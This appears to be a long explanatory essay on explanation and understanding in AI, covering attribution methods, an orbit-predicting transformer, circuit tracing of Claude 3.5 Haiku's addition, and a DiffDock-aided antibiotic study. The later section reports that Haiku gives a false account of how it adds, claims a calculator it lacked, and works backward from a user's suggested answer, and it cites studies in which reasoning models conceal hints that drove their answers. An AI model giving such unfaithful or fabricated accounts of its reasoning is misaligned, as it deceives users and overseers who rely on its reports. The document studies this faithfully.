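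Several studies found that SHAP and LIME, two popular attribution methods, rarely agree with each other. In another study, most kinds of saliency map looked very similar for a trained network and for one with random weights, so the maps can't have revealed much about what the trained network had learned.

The independent and conditional draws give different attributions for x₂, but this isn't a failure because the criterion applies only to methods with the same goal. Methods can also agree and still fail the requirement to explain different models differently. Every complete method gives the drug dose a share of 4 in both model A and model B. A doctor who had only model A would see that the methods agree but couldn't discover this failure.

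The programs x₁ and x₂ are a problem for the second criterion. Schuster and Boge suggest that we can usually measure the difference between two models by comparing their outputs. These two programs have identical outputs on the hospital's data, so a robust method should explain them similarly. Independent draws correctly show which input each program uses, but they would fail the criterion because they give 0.5 and 0 for one program and 0 and 0.5 for the other. Conditional draws would pass. Schuster and Boge accept that a comparison of models may sometimes have to include their internal structure, which would distinguish the two programs. But to compare neural networks this way, we would already need to know something about how they work inside.

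## A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

A feature attribution can show at best which inputs a network used, not whether the network has learned a theory of what it predicts. That is easiest to investigate where people already have the theory. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler found very accurate regularities in these orbits in the early seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton explained them several decades later.

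### What Newton added to Kepler

Kepler's third law says that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun:

T² = k r³.

If we measure T in years and r in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun, k is 1. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far away, so its period should be the square root of 5.2³, or 11.9 years, which matches its observed period.

To derive the law for a circular orbit, we need the force that keeps a planet of mass m on its circle. This is mv²/r, the same formula as for the car on the icy bend. Friction supplied the force there, and here the Sun's gravity supplies it. Newton's law of gravitation gives its strength as GMm/r², where M is the Sun's mass and G is a constant of nature. The planet covers a distance of 2πr in time T, so v = 2πr/T, and

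GMm/r² = mv²/r = 4π²mr/T²

T² = (4π²/GM) r³.

Hempel would have accepted this as an explanation of Kepler's law, since it derives the law from more general ones. The derivation also adds to Kepler's law by showing that the constant k is 4π²/GM, so it depends on the mass of the central body. Callisto, one of Jupiter's moons, is 1.88 million kilometres from Jupiter. With the planets' constant, it would complete an orbit in about 12 hours, but it takes 16.7 days, about 32.4 times as long. The constant for Jupiter's moons is therefore 32.4², or about 1,050, times as large as the planets' constant, which matches Jupiter's mass of about 1/1,050 of the Sun's.

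We can also work out that if the Sun had twice its mass, every planet's period would be shorter by a factor of √2 at the same distance, and a year on Earth would last 258 days. No table of planetary periods contains this answer, because all the planets orbit the same Sun.

The theory even corrects the law slightly. Jupiter also pulls on the Sun, so M becomes the sum of the two masses, as in the version of the law used in *AI Noether* (Srivastava, Dash and colleagues, 2025). This shortens Jupiter's calculated period by about two days.

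### Few patterns, many facts

In 1974, the philosopher Michael Friedman proposed that science gives us understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept. Newton did this by showing that the periods of the planets, the periods of Jupiter's moons and the fall of an apple, which had been separate facts, all follow from the same few laws.

Independent facts are hard to count, so Philip Kitcher counted patterns of argument instead. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them in. One example is to work out the gravitational force on ___, set it equal to the force that its path requires, and solve for the unknown quantity. The blank can be filled with a planet, a moon or a satellite. According to Kitcher, explanatory arguments are those in the best overall system, which derives as many facts as possible from as few patterns as possible. The patterns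 must also be stringent, meaning that they restrict what can go in the blanks. Without this requirement, "God wanted ___, and whatever God wants happens" would count as an explanation of everything, because any fact could fill the blank.

The main objection to this view, called unificationism, is that a unifying argument need not follow the order of causes. Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why*, discuss an example from Aristotle. Heavenly bodies that don't twinkle are nearby, the planets don't twinkle, and so the planets are nearby. The argument is valid, but it reasons from effect to cause, since the planets' nearness is the reason they don't twinkle.

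Kitcher answered the similar objection about flagpoles and shadows by pointing out that we already derive the sizes of things from how they came into being, which works even for objects in the dark. Also deriving sizes from shadows would add a pattern but no new conclusions.

His answer works when the backward pattern covers less than the forward one, but it fails for some cases in Newton's theory. The laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time, so we can calculate where Mars is today from its position and velocity next year. As Eric Barnes pointed out in 1992, such backward arguments unify as much as the forward ones do. Yet where Mars will be next year doesn't explain where it is today.

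Kitcher replied more radically that we get our ideas of cause and effect from unifying arguments in the first place, so there is no separate causal order for the arguments to miss. That is hard to believe, because someone who salts an icy road and sees fewer skids learns about a cause without unifying anything. Interventions seem a better way to determine the direction. If a passing star pushed Mars off course today, Mars would be somewhere else next year, but nothing that happens next year can move it today. Unification still captures something that Kepler's law lacked, and it suggests looking in a network for one law that covers many different cases.

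### Ten million simulated solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems. Each had a star with 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass and up to ten planets, which did not affect one another. They recorded every body's position weekly in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. They then trained a 109-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in each sequence.

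The network predicted orbits in unfamiliar solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its mean squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had repeated the planet's last position.

To test whether these predictions relied on Newton's theory, the researchers fine-tuned the network, training it a little further to predict the force on a planet instead of its position. For eight orbits from our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points. A network that already represented orbits in Newton's way should have needed little more than that, but this one predicted the force poorly at the other points. As a control, they gave the true positions, velocities and masses to a very simple program that looked up the two most similar known cases, and it predicted the forces well.

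In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, a method that builds formulas from basic operations and searches for a simple one that fits. Applied to five samples of the network's predictions, which the researchers called galaxies, it produced five different laws:

```
Newton     m1 × m2 / r²

Galaxy 1   (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m2)
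Galaxy 2   cos(cos(2.19 × m1))
Galaxy 3   cos(sin(0.48 / m1))
Galaxy 4   sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1)
Galaxy 5   cos(cos(exp(m2)))
```

Three of the five don't contain the distance at all. With the control program's predictions, the same method recovered Newton's law every time.

A planet's mass cancels out of its orbit, as the car's mass did on the bend, so nobody could work out the full force from positions alone, and the test might seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including the true force at two points from each test system in the fine-tuning data. In the test on our own solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the planet's mass. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

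The result does not depend on the concept of force either. In another test, they fine-tuned the network on 100 small data sets, each time to predict a different combination of the quantities that determine an orbit in Newton's theory. The network often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal rules of thumb. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, call this the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. But the five formulas are weaker evidence for separate rules than they look, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. If that function is messy, symbolic regression could easily produce a different bad formula for each sample. The formulas do show that the predictions don't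 follow Newton's law.

The network could also have done its original task perfectly without Newton's law. Each simulated planet repeats the same ellipse forever because no other planet disturbs it. Real planets do disturb one another, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune by applying Newton's theory to irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

The researchers fine-tuned a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello to reconstruct the board instead. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had apparently kept little beyond the information needed to predict moves.

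### A transformer that computes forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with a random code for each bin. It therefore had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it couldn't compute accurate distances or forces.

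Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. Small errors then built up until the predicted planets fell into the Sun or flew away. To make the network more robust, the researchers added random noise to the past positions during training. Finally, they varied how many past positions the network could use.

They looked for forces inside the network with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, fitted to match some quantity as closely as possible. These are the approximate R² values for the best match:

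| | Last 2 positions | Last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Shape and size of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given a long history of positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler did. When it is given only two positions, it computes something very close to Newton's force. The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, so anyone choosing between them by accuracy would have rejected the more Newtonian one.

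The reason for the change is fairly simple. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a Δt²,

where a is the acceleration, or force divided by mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and only the last one makes it curve. A network that has just two positions can hardly predict the next one without computing a.

Liu and colleagues describe their changes as general assumptions that don't build in the law of gravity. The changes don't include that law, but Liu and colleagues chose two positions because two are enough in Newton's mechanics, so they supplied part of the theory. All their simulated planets also orbited a sun of the same mass. If the mass had varied, two positions would not have been enough to determine how strongly the sun pulls. The network found how force depends on distance, but it could not have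 learned why Jupiter's moons have a different constant.

Other researchers build more physics into their systems. Vafa and colleagues mention work by Lemos and others in 2023, in which a network recovered the law of gravitation after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) describes Physics-JEPA, which works out the starting state from a pair of images and then uses a separate mechanics module to calculate how that state changes.

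### Lamps in an earthquake

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, obtained a more favourable result without building in any mechanics. They trained six video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of lamps hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training rewarded only matching the videos, with no penalty for breaking a physical law.

A pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. Its period is 7.1% longer for a swing of 60 degrees than for one of 10 degrees. By the researchers' measure, this effect made up less than 1% of the motion in the training videos, but five of the six generators reproduced it. The researchers also intervened halfway through videos by halving the shaking, stopping it or replacing it with different shaking. No such changes occurred in the training videos. The best generator, Wan, followed 60 of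 the 63 changes accurately.

A further test shows how a probe can mislead. The researchers gave each generator a single image of a lamp being released from 60 degrees. In most of the videos from one generator, Hunyuan, the lamp stayed where it was, which would suggest that it had no weight. But when they gave Hunyuan two seconds of a real swing ending in the same position, the lamp swung correctly. Hunyuan had learned how a pendulum moves but couldn't work out the lamp's state from one image.

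Still, a law for lamps covers much less than Newton's theory. With Newton's theory, we can work out that the same lamp would take about 2.5 times as long to swing on the Moon, and that the gravity that makes it swing on Earth also keeps the Moon in its orbit. The training videos contained only one strength of gravity, so the generators could not learn what depends on it.

### Programs that search for equations

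Some programs search for a law directly. *Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) describes two main methods. One is genetic programming, which Tiddi used to find her formula for ranking paths. The other is sparse regression, which starts with a long list of possible terms and keeps as few as it can. Both give up some accuracy for simplicity, in the hope that a simple formula will also hold in new conditions. The network with two positions is a better example of this than the one Vinuesa and colleagues give, Kepler's ellipses. They say the ellipses were less accurate than Ptolemy's system, but Kepler's tables were far more accurate than the older ones.

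A formula that fits the data may still be only a regularity, so other programs compare it with a theory. *AI Descartes* (2021), which rediscovered Kepler's third law, combines symbolic regression with a reasoning module that helps choose the candidate formula most likely to generalise. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (2023) measured how much a theory helps. The program found Kepler's law from 46 data points when it had all but one of the necessary axioms, but needed at least 71 when it had none.

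AI Noether, the system by Srivastava and colleagues, works in the opposite direction. It starts with a law that the known axioms can't explain and looks for the missing axiom. A simplified version for circular orbits takes one line. If we know that the force on a planet is 4π²mr/T² and that T² = kr³, then

F = 4π²mr / (kr³) = 4π²m / (kr²),

so the force must weaken with the square of the distance. AI Noether does this sort of thing with algebra that works for any set of polynomial equations. It finds all the solutions that satisfy both the axioms and the law, divides them into their simplest parts, and tests whether any equation that defines a part would complete the derivation. When the researchers removed the law of gravitation from five axioms, the program returned it as the only candidate. When they removed two or three axioms at once, it succeeded in 5 of 10 cases.

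The result is a real derivation, with a theory that anyone can read. But people supplied the other axioms, and the version of Kepler's law they gave the program already contained G and both masses, which Kepler didn't know were relevant.

### How to tell whether a network has a theory

A system may have a theory and not apply it, so the failures that Vafa and colleagues found do not prove that their network contained no theory. They also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 times, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the others. The prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces. With Newton's law, a single known force and the distances would have been enough, but most of the predictions were poor. These models can certainly state Newton's law, but they didn't apply it to the numbers.

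On the other hand, a theory that a network never applies outside its training task lacks much of what we want from a theory. This is the best argument for the fine-tuning test. Newton's laws are valuable because we can use them to answer questions that Kepler never considered, but the network could not use whatever it had learned to answer a closely related question about the same orbits.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats understanding as a matter of degree. He holds that a system understands some property of its target if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, connects reliably with the target and supports good predictions. He argues that neural networks often have such understanding, but in fragments that are "only weakly unifying". That seems a fair description of a network that can continue any elliptical orbit but can't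 find the force that governs it.

Even a successful linear probe doesn't show that the network uses the quantity it finds. To test this, we could change the quantity inside the network and see whether the predictions change as expected. In the units Liu and colleagues use, a planet at distance 1 has an acceleration of 1, and a time step is 0.2. Doubling the force that the probe found should therefore move the next predicted position about 0.04 closer to the sun. If the position didn't move, the network would be making its predictions in some other way.

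Even if it did move, that would be evidence only for a force law in one kind of orbit. Better evidence for a theory would come from a network that was trained on planets, moons and pendulums together and used the same internal quantity for all three. If we then doubled the sun's mass, a change absent from the training data, the network should predict that the planets' periods shorten by a factor of √2 and that those of Jupiter's moons stay the same.

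Researchers can design these tests because they already know Newton's theory. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can only detect what someone thought to look for, and that their network never outputs an equation. In a field where nobody has the theory yet, a network might compute the right quantity without anyone recognising it.

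## How a language model adds 36 and 59, and how it says it does

Addition is easier to look for inside a network than an unknown law, because researchers already know the right answers and several ways to reach them. They can also ask a language model how it got an answer and compare the reply with what they find inside. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024.

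The model correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. When the researchers asked how it had got this, its answer described adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens to make 9. Most people learn this method at school, but the researchers found a different one inside the network.

### Near 92 and ending in 5

The network computes the sum along two paths at once. One path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method behind the study, also distinguishes a third path of medium precision.

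The step from "6 and 9" to "ends in 5" works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs a step like this. Each unit adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. A single unit that detected sums equal to 5 would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. If the first number contributes p and the second contributes q, then

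[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)].

If both totals on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The unit would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which make 4 and 6. The network therefore needs an intermediate step to get from the two numbers to their exact sum.

The "6 and 9" step also occurs in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a list of references, it helps Haiku predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this step with the one for "9 and 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. Unlike the network that predicted orbits, Haiku uses the same learned step in several settings.

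### How the researchers drew the graph

The two paths come from an attribution graph, a diagram of which parts of a network contributed to an output and how strongly. The researchers could not simply use Haiku's own units, or neurons, as the parts, because a typical neuron is active for many unrelated things. They built the graph roughly as follows:

1. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of Haiku's layers of neurons from 30 million new units, called features. On average, only about 235 features are active for each word or piece of a word.
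2. They put the features in place of the neurons. The result is the replacement model.
3. They worked backwards from the output, 95. One feature's contribution to another is its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection, so the contributions to any feature simply add up.
4. They removed the parts that contributed least.
5. They labelled the remaining features and grouped similar ones by hand. To label the addition features, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active.

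The replacement model has no features for attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier words each position draws on. The researchers copy Haiku's attention patterns and hold them fixed, so the graph shows what information moved but not why. For example, on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the label beside 1945 but didn't show how the network had picked out 1945.

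The features also miss some of the neurons' activity. The researchers add the missing amounts back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. This correction makes the replacement model's output always match Haiku's on the chosen prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. The graph also normally leaves out inactive features, even though an answer may depend on one feature having switched off another.

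Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are the successes. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the inner workings of language models, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended work with these graphs.

### Suppressing the 6

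A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Haiku, so the researchers tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. They set a group of features to the negative of its normal value and recorded what changed:

| Features suppressed | Result |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | The last-digit path fails, the size path mostly survives, and the output is 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | The output is 91 |
| The approximate sizes of the two numbers | The size path fails, and the last-digit path survives |
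| "6 and 9" | The output spreads over a range of about 5 |

The 98 looks as if the network had added 9 to itself instead of to 6. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 = 12. It gave 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers.

The answer 98 also doesn't rule out carrying. Someone who used the school method but misread the 6 as a 9 would add 39 and 59, carry the 1 and get 98 too. Better evidence against carrying is that the size path still worked. In the school method, the tens digit depends on whether the ones add up to 10 or more, so interfering with the ones should disturb the tens too.

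A more decisive test would be to replace the "6 and 9" step with one for "1 and 2". With nothing to carry, the school method would give 83. The two-path method would give 93, the number near 92 that ends in 3.

The interventions also have limits. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed and usually intervened at whichever layers had the strongest effect. In a more general comparison, they made the same change in the replacement model and the original. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew over the following layers. So the tests support the broad outline of two paths much better than they support every connection in the graph.

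### Is the circuit a mechanism?

In 2000, the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed that explaining something often means describing its mechanism, the entities and activities organised so that together they produce it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that researchers who look for circuits in neural networks want this kind of explanation.

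Craver later offered a test of whether something is part of a mechanism. Changing the part should change how the whole behaves, and changing how the whole behaves should change the part. For example, jamming a heart valve interferes with pumping, and making the heart beat faster makes the valve open and close more often. The sound of the heartbeat also speeds up, but muffling it doesn't affect pumping, so the sound isn't part of the mechanism.

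The addition circuit does fairly well on this test. Suppressing features changes the answer, and the plots of 10,000 sums show that changing the sum changes which features are active. The features are the entities, and they activate or suppress one another. They are organised into two parallel paths that later join. The main doubt is about the entities, because the features come from the second network and the researchers chose how to group them.

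Some features could pass Craver's test without explaining much. Lindsey and colleagues found many that seem to indicate only that a prompt is about numbers. These help explain why the output was a number rather than a word, but not why it was 95 rather than 94.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a group of neurons with a similar role. He asked a small open model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and measured how far the right answer scored above the wrong one. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut this margin by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But giving the selected neurons the values they had in questions about other capitals hardly changed the margin. Their values were nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that they contained anything about Paris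 in particular. An experimenter who had only set them to zero might have wrongly concluded that they did.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez denies that neural networks contain mechanisms. In a mechanism, physical parts act on one another, whereas the units of a network only pass on numbers. The computer's hardware is physical, but a given step may run on different pieces of it each time the program runs.

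The interventions suggest an answer to this. On any particular run, some piece of hardware stores the number that corresponds to "ends in 6", and changing that number changed the output from 95 to 98. The number is therefore a cause of the output by Woodward's definition. Williams and colleagues add that mechanisms exist at many levels. A biologist can treat a nerve cell's firing as one simple activity or explain it through the channels that let ions into the cell, and neither description is the only real one. Páez himself thinks an account like Woodward's would suit neural networks better than a mechanical one.

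### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Even if a circuit passes these tests, another might pass them as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps, such as:

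```
(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)
```

The researchers deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then asked which logical step each unit in a circuit could be performing. On average, a circuit had 536 interpretations that fitted the activity of its units, or about 45,500 for the whole network.

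Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection or two, and a circuit that works alone may not be the one the complete network uses. But Méloux and colleagues also tried a stricter test. They changed an intermediate value in a proposed method, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs agreed. They tried only two methods, and both passed perfectly, with 159 different ways of matching them to the network. Interventions therefore don't guarantee a single explanation.

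The problem got worse in larger networks. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. The researchers also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

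These are toy networks, but Yavuz found a related result in three small language models. He used two-step questions such as a riddle about *The Lion King*, in which the first step leads to Simba and the second to Scar. He then gave 12 neurons the values they had when the model answered only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model rank the intermediate answer, such as Simba, above the final one. He tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12, and in 17 of the 28 cases he found two subsets with no neuron in common that were each enough to have this effect. Such pairs were more common when the model's original confidence in its answer was lower, although Yavuz regards that result as exploratory.

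This doesn't necessarily mean the evidence is inadequate. If two rocks hit a bottle at once, each hard enough to break it, a correct explanation includes both. A network may likewise have two routes to the same result. But Yavuz's experiment shows only that either subset can push the answer towards Simba, not that both do so when the model confuses the two characters without intervention.

One reply to Méloux and colleagues is that nobody needs a unique explanation. They themselves consider the view that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the network. Williams and colleagues argue that there is probably no single true way to divide a network into parts, and that researchers should choose one that suits their purpose.

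This works well when two accounts answer different questions or describe the same process at different levels. Addition may be such a case. Other researchers have described language models as adding with remainders, a bit like reading several clocks that go round at different speeds, and Ameisen and colleagues think their two paths are largely another view of the same calculation. The XOR accounts are harder to reconcile, because Méloux and colleagues kept the question and the level of detail fixed. If a unit computes "a AND b" in one account and "a OR b" in another, someone who needs to know what that unit does can't accept both.

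Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They consider stricter criteria more promising, such as requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network, including the parts it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a real case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third found each of them partly right.

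### Can a network be too complicated to explain?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that complexity never makes a thing inexplicable. If we replace one law in an explanation with a thousand laws that jointly imply it, the conclusion still follows, so we still have an explanation, though a much harder one to read. They would explain a network's output by listing its weights and its input.

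Páez answers that the claim is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the output, whether or not anyone can describe it. It is false if it means we can always give a true description of what produced the output. Páez thinks we can't do this for a deep network because many different sets of weights would perform equally well, and nobody can verify which set produced the output.

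But that is a problem only for people who can't see the weights. The company that trained a network has them in a file, and anyone can download the weights of an open model, as Yavuz did. Páez's argument does apply to a doctor who uses a commercial program over the internet.

His stronger argument is that we couldn't make sense of the weights even if we had them all. Reading a billion weights at one per second would take about 32 years, and the reader would be no closer to understanding the answer. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher can accept this, because they say their claim is only about whether something is an explanation, not how good an explanation it is.

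So a person can have an explanation without being able to grasp it, even when the explanation is simple. In an example Páez takes from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a student correctly answers that carbon dioxide causes global warming, but she can't do anything with that answer because she knows nothing about the greenhouse effect.

Páez suggests that for neural networks we should seek understanding instead of explanations, and that we can judge understanding by how well people use what they know. One sign of understanding is the ability to work out what would happen if something were different. By this measure, the two-path account of addition is better than the list of weights, because a person can use it to work out in her head what would happen if a "9 and 9" step replaced the "6 and 9" step. With the list, she would have to run the network to find out.

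However, an understandable account leaves things out. Ameisen and colleagues measured this with a completeness score on one of their graphs, for a prompt about an acronym. The score is roughly the share of the influences on the important parts that the graph accounts for.

| Parts left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A diagram with 27 parts fits on a page, but it leaves out more than 40% of what matters. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher could correctly reply that the complete explanation still exists, but the person who has to make a decision about the network will have only the diagram.

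### What the model wrote about carrying the 1

Anyone can understand Haiku's explanation about carrying, and it is the only one most users would ever see. But it appears to be false as an account of why the model printed 95. The researchers redrew the graph for the conversation in which they asked the question and found the same features as before, so the network had not switched to carrying there.

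Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training texts, in which people describe carrying. It learned to add because training strengthened whatever connections gave the right number, and no text describes those connections. When MYCIN displayed a rule, it drew on the same record that had produced its question, whereas Haiku's reply has no such link to the calculation.

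The reply is still a sound justification of the answer, because six and nine make 15 and carrying the 1 gives 95. It explains why 36 + 59 equals 95. Why the model printed 95 is a different question, just as why patients die is a different question from why a program printed "low risk".

The two methods can produce different mistakes, so a teacher who believed Haiku's reply would look for the wrong ones. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85, and she can make this mistake only when the ones add up to 10 or more. In the two-path method, a bad estimate of the size could lead to either 85 or 105. It could also cause a wrong answer to a sum like 31 + 52, where there is nothing to carry.

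### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Haiku wrote about carrying after it had given the answer. Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model then produces its answer from text that includes these steps, so the steps can affect the answer. They can still be an inaccurate account of how the model produced them.

Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples. In one, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it did work out the root of 64. In the other two, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. In one of these, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph suggested that it had guessed.

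In the last example, the user mentioned having worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The final step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The network divided 4 by 5 and wrote down 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. (The true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees.)

| Problem | What the graph suggests | True report? | Sound justification? |
|---|---|---|---|
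| 36 + 59, explained afterwards | Two paths | No | Yes |
| Square root of 0.64 | Root of 64 | Yes | Yes |
| Cosine, "with a calculator" | A guess | No | No |
| Cosine, after the user suggests 4 | 4 divided by 5 | No | No |

The researchers checked the last case without relying on the graph. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. When they did the same with the square root, Haiku's responses sometimes wavered but always ended with the correct answer.

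This kind of test works on any model, because it needs only the prompt and the output. Miles Turpin and colleagues used it in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They biased the models towards certain answers, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the correct option was always "A". They reviewed 426 explanations for answers that followed the bias, and only one mentioned the bias.

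In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested models that write long chains of thought. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so these figures may not hold for newer ones.

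Adding the hint is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and the change in the answer is good evidence that the hint made a difference. Every explanation leaves something out. The driver on the icy bend could leave out friction because she could expect her listener to know about it, but someone who reads only the model's reasoning can't know that a hint determined the answer. The test also detects only the causes that researchers have planted, so a model that mentioned every hint might still misreport how it adds.

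If the hint was right, a chain of thought that omits it may still contain a valid argument for the right answer. A student who wants to know whether the answer is correct can check each step without knowing how the model came to write it. But the hospital that is thinking of buying the model needs to know what happens when a doctor's note in the patient's file suggests the wrong diagnosis, and a valid argument in a case where the note was right doesn't show that.

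## An antibiotic whose mechanism was predicted and then tested

A language model's account of its own reasoning is hard to check, but a prediction about bacteria is easier because a laboratory can grow them and test it. In October 2025, Jon Stokes's group at McMaster University in Canada and researchers at MIT published a study in *Nature Microbiology* of a new antibiotic, enterololin. A trained model had predicted which part of the bacterium the drug attacks, and the group then tested the prediction.

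### One molecule out of about 11,000

Stokes wanted a drug for people with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut that some strains of *E. coli* can make worse. Most antibiotics also kill harmless gut bacteria. According to an outside review by Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues (2026), *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials*, Stokes's group tested about 11,000 compounds on one of the harmful strains and then filtered the results by molecular weight, structure and other properties. Only enterololin was left. In Nature's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance*, Denise Catacutan, the doctoral student who led the work, attributed this to luck. The reviewers' own laboratories work on a compound that attacks the same part of the cell as enterololin.

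An ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli* stopped growing at 32 micrograms of enterololin per millilitre. A strain with a leaky outer membrane and no working drug pumps stopped at 0.03125 micrograms, or 1/1,024 of that concentration. A strain from a patient became as sensitive as the leaky strain when the researchers added SPR741, which disrupts the outer membrane. So enterololin was very potent once it got into the cell, but these results didn't show what it did there.

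### A prediction in 100 seconds

*E. coli* has roughly 4,000 genes, of which about 300 are essential, as Stokes explained in CityNews' *AI helps Ont. researcher discover breakthrough antibiotic treatment for bowel disease* (2025). Any of the essential ones might have been involved. (The same article credits AI with finding the compound too, but MIT's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* (2025) describes a laboratory screen.)

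Stokes asked for help from MIT, where Gabriele Corso and Regina Barzilay had developed DiffDock, a model that predicts how a small molecule will fit into a protein. It starts with guesses about the molecule's position and refines them step by step, using what it learned from known structures of molecules attached to proteins. DiffDock took 100 seconds to predict that enterololin attacks a group of proteins called LolCDE, according to *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD* (Dillon, 2025).

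Biologists already knew that LolCDE helps move lipoproteins, which are proteins with a fatty anchor, to the outer membrane of *E. coli*. The bacterium makes about 110 kinds, and most of them belong there. LolCDE pulls these out of the inner membrane and passes them to a carrier, which takes them across the gap between the two membranes. If LolCDE stops working, the outer membrane lacks essential parts, and some of the lipoproteins stuck in the inner membrane are toxic there. *Countering Gram-Negative Antibiotic Resistance*, a 2019 review, had already proposed LolCDE as a target for new drugs.

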